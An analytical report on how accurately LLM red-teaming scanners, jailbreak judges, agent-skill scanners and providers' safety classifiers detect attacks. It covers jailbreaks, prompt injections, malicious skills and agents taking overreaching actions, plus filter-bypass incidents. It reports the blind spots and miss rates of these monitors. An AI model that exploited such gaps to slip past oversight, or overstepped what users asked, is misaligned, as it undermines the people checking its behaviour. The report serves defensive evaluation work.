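| 0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 12.7% |
| 10% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 36.5% |

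This detector overstates the attack success rate when fewer than about 21% of attacks succeed and understates it when more do. It also understates improvements, so if developers halve the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate falls by only about a sixth.

Two models can get different scores even if they are equally vulnerable and the detector is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which half of the attacks succeed on each of two systems and the detector is right 80% of the time on both. The scanner reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the detector has 76% recall and a 16% false positive rate on the first system, and 90% recall and a 30% false positive rate on the second. In a real case they cite, two detectors often counted a harmless type of response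 from Claude 2.1 as a successful attack, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Repeated attempts make at least one false positive more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, a model that resists every attack will still have a hit@5 (at least one hit in five tries) of 41%.

### Four scanners on the same models

Researchers at the technology company Fujitsu published the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024). They ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models, using about 5,000 prompts in total.

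The version of garak used in the experiments mostly sent fixed prompts and searched the responses for particular strings. Meta's CyberSecEval mainly tests whether a model writes insecure code. It either gives the model the ten lines before a known insecure passage or describes the task in words, then checks the model's code against rules written by Meta's security experts.

PyRIT, from Microsoft, uses one language model to write attacks and another to judge the responses. In a multi-turn attack, the judge also decides whether to continue the conversation. Users can edit the instructions for both models, which makes PyRIT flexible but more work to use. Giskard, from a company of the same name, starts with a description of the application. One language model turns the description into safety requirements, another writes attacks tailored to them, and a judge checks each response against the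 requirements.

garak had by far the widest coverage, with 3,947 prompts. CyberSecEval had 1,008, PyRIT had 330 and Giskard had 190. All four included jailbreaks, and their reported success rates were very different:

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
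| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |

The ranking of the models also differs between scanners, with Command R doing worst in garak's test and Mistral Small in PyRIT's. Much of the difference could come from the attacks, since each scanner sent its own. Brokman and colleagues treat garak's high rates as a sign that its attacks are the most effective. But the rates come from garak's own detectors, so false hits could also have raised them.

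The team labelled 1,045 responses by hand to check the detectors. garak's largest error margin was 26%, on one category of attacks against Command R. The team equates this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. If that means garak missed 37% of them, its recall was 63%, the figure in the example above. Its margins were smaller for jailbreaks and malicious code, between 11% and 18%.

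The 37% error rate also rests on a narrow sample. The category contained 2,852 prompts, but its labelled examples were 90 prompts from two families of attack. One of these, "misleading", tests whether a model supports false claims. The paper's list of garak's attacks puts another family, "continuation", in that category, so the error rate may not apply to most of the prompts.

Brokman and colleagues found that PyRIT and Giskard, the scanners with language-model judges, were the most reliable, with PyRIT slightly ahead. However, some of the published error margins are implausibly small. One garak category has a margin of 0.12%, but it has only 60 labelled responses, so a single mistake would be 1.7%. These margins may be fractions with a percent sign added, so that 0.12% should read 12%. If so, the average margin would be 11% for Giskard, 12% for PyRIT, 15% for garak and 16% for CyberSecEval.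 The scanners with language-model judges would still be the most reliable, but Giskard would be slightly ahead of PyRIT. All four scanners probably make more mistakes in ordinary use, because the team left ambiguous responses out of the labelled set.

The paper's examples show how the two kinds of detector go wrong. In one garak test, a string-matching detector looked for a character's name followed by a colon. The jailbroken model used the name without the colon, so garak recorded a failed attack. In a Giskard test, the requirements, which a language model wrote, included a way for users to report problems, although the application was described as working without outside mechanisms. The target model refused an illegal request, but the judge counted the response as a failure because it lacked a reporting mechanism.

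### garak's detectors against a language-model judge

Members of the same Fujitsu group tested garak in more depth for *When Scanners Lie*, published in March 2026. They ran version 0.13.2 on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories. They ran every scan three times and collected about 23,000 pairs of prompts and responses. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes their answers nearly the same each time, so the number of distinct cases is probably closer to 8,000.

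The team had the same responses judged by garak's built-in detectors and by Grok 4.1, a general-purpose language model given the same general instructions for every category. About 82% of garak's detectors follow fixed rules, such as string matching. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and in six categories they disagreed on more than half. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% for the "continuation" category to 97% for "misleading", one of the two families behind the 37% error rate in 2024.

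Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right, or even that the reported rates differ. If two judges disagree on 30% of responses but half of the disagreements go each way, they report the same attack success rate. The team therefore had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 categories without access to the other verdicts. It received the probe's goal, the prompt and the response, and had to work through a series of checks before deciding. "Accuracy" in this study means agreement with GPT-5.2:

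| Category | garak's default detectors | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (support for false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware generation | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence (departing from the expected output) | 37.0% | 100% |
| DAN (role-play jailbreaks) | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| Topic (controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding (attacks in encoded text) | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| Latent injection (instructions inside documents) | 89.3% | 91.3% |
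| Package hallucination (invented software packages) | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Leak replay (repeating training text) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| TAP (automatically generated jailbreaks) | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Average of all 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The average gives every category the same weight, so a few very poor detectors lower it sharply. The first three rows account for about 62% of the gap between the two averages. In the other 19 categories, the default detectors average 81% and Grok averages 88%. A developer whose scan doesn't include those first three categories would gain much less from switching to Grok.

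Judges other than Grok also had this advantage. GPT-4o averaged 85.3%, and Phi-4, a smaller open model from Microsoft, averaged 82.0%. A majority vote of all three reached 88.1%, slightly less than Grok alone, because the two weaker judges could outvote it.

#### What better verdicts cost

Using Grok costs money for every token it reads, while a string search costs almost nothing. The team calculated the effect of replacing garak's detectors with Grok one by one, starting with the largest gain in accuracy. The first few replacements raised average accuracy from 72% to 81.9% and added $0.15 to a scan that itself cost about $14 to $15. The next group raised accuracy to 88.6% and brought the total added cost to $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements, then fell to 89.3% when Grok judged all 22 categories, which added $5.25.

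Replacing all of garak's detectors with Grok was not the best choice. The detectors were more accurate in four categories, including leak replay and TAP. In latent injection, Grok was only two points more accurate, yet that category accounted for 47% of the tokens it processed because the prompts contain long documents.

The steep early gains matter more than the exact peak, because the peak is only 0.6 points above full replacement and the team chose the order of replacement using the same data they used to measure the result. The $5.25 excludes the cost of running GPT-5.2, which a developer would have to do at least once to find out which detectors to replace.

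### How far the reference labels can be trusted

The accuracy figures depend on how well GPT-5.2 labelled the responses. *When Scanners Lie* checked this by having its first author label 200 responses from the 25 categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with 93% of those labels, with a kappa of 0.85. GPT-5.2 counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four successful ones.

A 7% error rate for GPT-5.2 is too small to explain Grok's lead over garak's default detectors. In the worst case for Grok, it made all of GPT-5.2's mistakes and the detectors made none of them. Grok's true accuracy would then be 89.3 − 7 = 82.3%, still above the detectors' 72.4 + 7 = 79.4%. If the mistakes were unrelated, the true figures would be about 96% for Grok and 76% for the detectors. But the 7% estimate comes from only 200 labels, so the error rate could be as high as 11%, and in the worst case any rate above about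 8.5% would put the detectors ahead.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that the other three had all misjudged. Part of Grok's agreement with GPT-5.2 may therefore come from shared errors.

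The results are more reliable for some categories than for others. The human check covered only about eight responses per category. GPT-5.2 was wrong on four of those for encoding and three for topic, so the small differences between Grok and the default detectors in these categories mean very little. In malware generation, it was wrong at most once. To erase Grok's 75-point lead there, GPT-5.2 would have to be wrong on at least 37% of responses, nearly always in Grok's favour. That is unlikely, though eight responses can't rule it out. The result for the misleading category has some independent support, because the Fujitsu group's hand labels from 2024 also showed high error rates in a sample that included this category.

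In some categories, a string search or lookup may be more reliable than GPT-5.2, the reference. For leak replay, which tests whether a model repeats text from its training data, garak can compare the response with the known text. But GPT-5.2's instructions didn't include that text as a separate item, so it may have had to rely on memory. Similarly, garak can check package names against its saved registries, while a language model without a registry has to guess whether an unfamiliar package exists. The default detectors' scores of 88.0% and 90.3% in these two categories could therefore be too low, and Grok's 96.3% on packages could partly reflect guesses it shared with GPT-5.2.

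The first author used the same criteria for success as the language-model judges, so the 93% shows that GPT-5.2 applied those criteria much as a person would, but not that they are right for every application. On controversial topics, no judge agreed with GPT-5.2 more than 62.5% of the time, and the study suggests rewriting or removing tests with such ambiguous goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known set of 160 prompts intended to break AI companies' usage policies. They judged that one of the ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibits, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. On prompts like these, even a detector that recognised compliance perfectly would count some acceptable responses as failures.

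### Language-model judges checked against people

Studies with human labels show that replacing a string search with a language model doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and models' responses to them. Three people labelled each response, and the majority verdict counted as correct. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short instruction.

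Gao's figures imply that people considered 270 of the responses, or 45%, harmful. From that, one can calculate the attack success rate that each judge would report:

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
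| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

The same responses could therefore make a model look either fairly safe or very unsafe. The three general-purpose models are much smaller than Grok 4.1, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so their low recall is weak evidence of how well the best current judges perform. But it gives developers reason to be careful about using a small local model to save money. Gao also found that changes that leave the harmful content intact can mislead all four judges.

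Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This works well for the HarmBench classifier here, giving 44%. It can't help Qwen2.5-7B, which mainly errs by missing attacks. It would also fail for a safer model, because precision depends on how many attacks succeed. If only 5% of attacks worked, the HarmBench classifier would report about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would still give 17%. The correction that uses recall and the false positive rate avoids this problem, as long as both rates stay the same on the new model.

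Scanners may misjudge attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was far less accurate than in Gao's test, where it scored 90%. The team attacked four open models with five methods, collected 6,642 human labels, and balanced the data so that half of the responses were harmful. On responses to plain harmful requests, the classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. Another judge, JailJudge, had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's responses, depending on the attack.

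To save effort, the team labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This made the test unusually hard because it removed the plain refusals, which are common in an ordinary scan and easy to judge. The results therefore don't measure a judge's accuracy over a whole scan or how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed.

According to the published counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) harmful. The paper reverses the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its description of the ratings fits the counts. Attacks that retry many times benefited most from false hits. In one comparison, the attack method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the team corrected for precision.

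Some studies now publish their judge's error rates. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which tests automated attacks, checked three judges on 300 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity. gpt-oss-20b had an F1 of 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen3-8B 62%. For gpt-oss-20b, the team estimated a false positive rate of 12% and a miss rate of 15%, and concluded that the reported success rate would be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true rate.

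That conclusion holds only for some models. With those error rates, the formula at the start of this section gives

reported rate − true rate = 0.12 − 0.27*p*

The two kinds of error nearly cancel when between 35% and 54% of attacks succeed. The judge overstates the success rate by 9 percentage points if only 10% succeed, and understates it by about 10 if 80% succeed. A judge good enough for a study of strong attacks on weak models could therefore nearly double the apparent failure rate of a fairly safe model.

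*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes replacing the single open-ended judgement with several simpler tasks that an ordinary language model can do. The method is designed to avoid false hits, even if it misses some successful attacks. This suits fairly safe models, where false hits distort the estimate most. So far the team has tested it only on small models and single responses.

### Later versions of garak

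The 72% figure is for garak 0.13.2, and the project has since reached version 0.18.0. Its documentation now lists several language-model judges. One checks for refusals, and another checks whether the response achieves the probe's goal. A third, for jailbreaks, requires the response to contain harmful content that addresses the request, so a model that agrees but provides nothing harmful should pass. For multi-turn attacks, garak has versions of the refusal and jailbreak judges that can skip the intermediate turns and score only the attacking turn.

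These additions address some of the errors the Fujitsu group found, but they don't show that a standard scan is now more accurate. The old list of refusal phrases is still available alongside the newer refusal classifier, and the result depends on which detector each probe uses. The default judge is Llama 3 70B, which is much older than Grok 4.1 and wasn't tested in *When Scanners Lie*. Developers can choose a different judge, but then they can't compare their results with scans that used the default. The project's F1 grades can help them choose, although the grades don't give error rates for the developer's model.

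Reading a sample of the responses is a more direct check. Suppose a scan of 1,000 responses reports 153 hits, as in the example at the start of this section. A developer could read 100 of the hits and 100 of the 847 passes. If 41 of the hits and four of the passes turn out to be successful attacks, the estimated true rate is

0.153 × 0.41 + 0.847 × 0.04 = 9.7%

This requires no assumptions about how the detector performs on other models. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passes, because four successful attacks in 100 are compatible with a true share of about 2% to 10%. Since there are so many passes, that range alone could put the overall rate anywhere from about 8% to 15%. A developer with time to read more responses should therefore read mostly passes, even though the scanner marked them as safe.

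## What is known from tools in live use

Outsiders can rarely examine a filter's verdicts on live traffic. The main exception is public registries of "skills" for AI agents, which display their scanners' verdicts. Nearly all the figures on filters inside commercial products come from the companies that run them.

### Scanners that check agent skills

A skill is a set of instructions for an AI agent, often packaged with scripts, for a task such as editing spreadsheets. The agent follows the instructions with whatever access the user has granted it, so a malicious skill gives an attacker the same access. Skill scanners examine a skill's files before people install it. Unlike garak, they don't send attacks to a model.

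*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The registry nearly doubled to 65,175 listings in three months. ClawHub shows verdicts from three scanners. One uses a language model, one searches for risky patterns in the code and text (static analysis), and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus engines. All three covered 61,990 listings and disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446.

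As with garak's detectors, disagreement alone doesn't show which scanner is wrong. Two scanners can disagree and both be right, because they detect different things. For example, VirusTotal should pass a skill that contains no malware but requests far more access than it needs, while the language-model scanner should flag it.

To measure accuracy, Xiong and Zhang kept only listings whose latest version on the registry, including every file, matched their archived copy from March 2026. Only 276 listings qualified, of which 122 had at least one flag. From these they sampled 80 flagged and 100 unflagged skills, with at least one for every combination of flags. Two annotators labelled the 180 skills independently, without seeing the scanners' verdicts, and then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 needed a human review.

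The rates below weight each sampled skill by the number of skills it represents among the 276. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 18.7% (13.3–23.9) | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) |
| Static analysis | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 4.6% (1.5–8.0) | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 15.5% (12.3–19.1) | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) |

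The annotators would have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed, so agreement between the scanners doesn't prove that a skill is safe. Combined with the other published rates, this implies that a registry acting on a flag from any scanner would catch about 65% of the skills that need review. That is only four percentage points more than the language-model scanner catches alone, and the share of acceptable skills flagged would rise from 19% to 31%.

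The annotators flagged any clear concern that deserved a person's attention, whether or not the skill was malicious, so VirusTotal's low recall by that standard doesn't mean it misses malware. The 276 skills had not changed since March, and the rates may differ for newer or more actively maintained ones.

### Agreement without a reference set

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,453 skills from the same registry but has no human labels to check the scanners against. The team comes from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the three scanners. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged 48.7% of the skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. Of the flagged skills, 82% were flagged by only one scanner.

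Koc and colleagues emphasise that no two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged. The overlap is low largely because SkillSpector flags so many skills. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis did, and even if it had flagged all of them, the overlap would have been only 13.5%.

The scanners disagree partly because they specialise in different things. ClawHub gives each skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the suspicious skills but only 7% of the 206 malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 73% of the malicious ones. SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score to one skill that copied the user's meeting notes to local files, but ClawHub gave it a clean verdict because the skill disclosed what it did.

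However, these percentages don't measure recall. A language model produces the final verdict from input that includes the scanners' results, so a scanner can agree with the verdict partly because its own result influenced it.

### Known injections and the cost of finding them

Testers who plant an injection know what a scanner should find. Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLSECURER*, planted or collected 345 injections and compared their own scanner with three others. A scanner got credit only if it identified the injection itself, since a flag might refer to something else in the skill. The first four rows below show results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying language model. Results are given as a range where it was unclear whether some findings referred to the injection.

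| Scanner | Outside benchmark (165 injections) | The team's own benchmark (180) | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer | 100% | 100% | 8 cents |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 98.8% | 99.4% | 14 cents |
| Skill Scanner (Cisco) | 78.8–79.4% | 93.9% | 6 cents |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 47.3–85.5% | 53.9–93.9% | 15 cents |
| SkillSpector, no language model | 29.7–31.5% | 25.0–26.1% | none |
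| Skill Scanner, no language model | 0.6% | 2.2% | none |

SkillSecurer found three more of the 345 injections than SkillSpector did, and the test favoured SkillSecurer in several ways. The team chose Sonnet 5 because it worked best with SkillSecurer on the outside benchmark. They built their own benchmark from skills that SkillSecurer had already found clean, and they graded SkillSecurer with a different procedure from the one they used for its rivals. These advantages could not explain the much larger gap between scanners that use a language model and those that don't. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, SkillSecurer cost less than 2 cents per skill and still found 92% to 97% of the injections.

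False alarms are harder to compare. SkillSecurer flagged 45 (35%) of 130 probably harmless skills, though reviewers confirmed 74 of its 87 findings as real weaknesses. Mecca and colleagues compare the 15% of findings that were not confirmed with false positive rates from another benchmark, which were 42% for SkillSpector and 84% for Skill Scanner. Those rates appear to count flagged skills, not findings, so it is fairer to compare them with SkillSecurer's 35%.

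Other tests of Cisco's scanner produced very different results. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), it caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), it caught 10 of 65 malicious skills and flagged none of 13 harmless ones. On skills from unfamiliar sources in *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), it caught 2.5% of the malicious ones and flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. The tests used different skills and different rules for turning the scanner's alerts into a verdict, so a registry can't rely on any one of these figures for its own listings.

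Mecca and colleagues also looked at scanners on another catalogue, skills.sh, which shows verdicts from three security companies. At least one company had flagged 378 of 954 popular skills. Snyk had flagged 326, but that number falls to 61 without two broad warnings, one about third-party content and one about dependencies it couldn't verify. The first applies to almost any skill meant to read web pages. Users who get such warnings all the time may stop reading them.

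SkillSecurer flagged 168 of the same skills. To check whether the findings mattered, the team attacked five flagged skills in a sealed test environment, using six language models. The attacks succeeded in 13 of the 30 skill-model combinations, so whether a weakness is dangerous can depend on the model.

### Filters on providers' own traffic

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on filters in production. The table separates the company's measurements on real use from tests with planted or invented attacks.

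| System | Real use | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for weapons-related requests | 0.05% of queries flagged in a month | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |
| Claude Code's action classifier, first report | 0.4% of 10,000 employee actions wrongly blocked; 17% of 52 overreaching actions missed | 5.7% of 1,000 invented data leaks missed |
| The same classifier, August 2026 | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions, against 6.3% with manual approval | 89% of planted dangerous commands blocked, against 13.6% by people |

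#### The weapons filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these systems, which is meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A very small classifier checks the model's internal activations on every query and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In December 2025 the team ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The small classifier escalated about 55,000 of every million queries and the system flagged about 500, so the larger classifier cleared more than 99% of what it received.

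Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged. The false positive rate should therefore be at most about 0.05%. Neither source reports how many of the flagged queries were real attacks, so a developer can't calculate precision from them.

Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals over an unguarded model, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that it was not statistically significant. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design on production traffic, it flagged 0.073% of queries, which would make the drop about a third.

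The savings in computing are more impressive. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the older figure from the length of 1,000 sampled exchanges. Both figures measure computing, so they don't show how much longer users wait for an answer.

#### Claude Code's action classifier

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not tool results, a design similar to Google's best defence for Gemini 2.0. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of real actions by employees' agents. A slower second check reduced this to 0.4%.

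If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked and the errors are independent, an agent that takes 100 such actions has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic limits the damage by having the agent try another approach after a block, and by returning control to the user after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total.

The 17% miss rate is less certain because it rests on only 52 actions. If the classifier missed nine of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Most of the actions were cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted, not attacks. A separate filter scans tool results for injections and adds a warning for the agent, but Anthropic gives no error rates for it on real traffic.

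Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms could equally explain the figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions each would include a blocked action.

The comparison with manual approval in the table comes from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and a language model graded the harm. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. The laboratory experiment is a better comparison because each of 1,053 paid testers received one planted dangerous command, and the classifier judged the same commands. But the testers weren't working on their own projects,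 and they might have been more careful if they had been.

Anthropic also commissioned an outside test of indirect injections, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the success rate was 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all the attacks by themselves, so the test showed little about what the filters added.

#### Different units and deliberate false alarms

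Providers sometimes count sessions instead of requests, which makes their figures hard to compare. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its filters sent requests to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A filter that triggered on one request in 1,000 would affect about 5% of sessions with 50 requests each.

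Anthropic deliberately gave Fable 5's cybersecurity filter a "safety margin", which blocks some harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The effect on particular kinds of work can be much greater than the average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on one benchmark, ProgramBench. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives while it refined its classifiers, so an error rate from one month may be out of date by the next.

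OpenAI has disclosed more about the computing power its safety systems use than about their errors. Besides running its compute-intensive safety reasoning model, it monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that this monitoring uses significant computing power.

### Incidents involving deployed filters

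In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an injection bypass the product's filters. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026 because of a jailbreak, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026).

Both cases show that a filter in a major product can fail badly enough to require a fix or a withdrawal. They don't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other attacks the same filters stopped or missed.

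### Scanning before release

Some companies now build scanning into the steps before deployment. Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, offers an automated risk assessment based on garak. *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes it as a preview feature that the company doesn't yet recommend for production use.

A language model first writes test prompts for eight kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech. garak sends each prompt to the target unchanged, and a second language model judges whether the target complies. If the target refuses, garak tries a series of increasingly aggressive attack techniques until one works or none are left. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that succeed at any stage.

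Developers can run the assessment on a model with and without guardrails to see what the guardrails contribute. If 40 of 100 prompts eventually succeed without guardrails and 15 succeed with them, the guardrails have cut the attack success rate from 40% to 15%. A small difference would be weaker evidence of an effect, because each run may generate different prompts.

The scoring method can make a target look safer or less safe than it is. If the target returns an error code, garak records a refusal without running the judge. This is correct when a guardrail has blocked the prompt, but it would also make an overloaded server appear safe. A single "complied" verdict marks a prompt as unsafe, so the judge's false positives add up over repeated attempts, as they do in hit@5.

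None of the eight default categories covers prompt injection. Developers can add categories for their own policies, and Red Hat gives the example of a bank that doesn't want its assistant to discuss executives' pay. But each category describes forbidden content, and an injection may not contain any. Even after a good result, a team releasing an agent would still need to test it on documents and tool results that contain planted instructions.

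### Attacks nobody noticed

A filter's record of flagged items can't include the attacks it missed. Anthropic's set of 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. If the unnoticed ones were harder for the classifier to recognise, its real miss rate is higher than 17%. Similarly, an application with no known incidents might have an excellent filter, few attackers or poor monitoring.

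Reviewers can estimate how many attacks a tool misses by reading a random sample of unflagged traffic, but the estimate is imprecise. If they read 3,000 unflagged requests and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of unflagged traffic. That could still mean nearly 1,000 missed attacks in a million unflagged requests. Reviewers may also fail to recognise an attack that looks like an ordinary instruction.

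Companies can plant test attacks in live traffic and count how many the filter catches. This lets them measure recall without searching for rare attacks, but the result covers only the kinds of attack they thought to plant.

Companies also miss some false alarms, because a user who is wrongly refused may reword the question or leave without complaining.

Outside researchers depend on what a platform publishes. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible and the registry stopped showing the text of users' comments. Anyone who wants to check the results will need the copies Xiong and Zhang saved.
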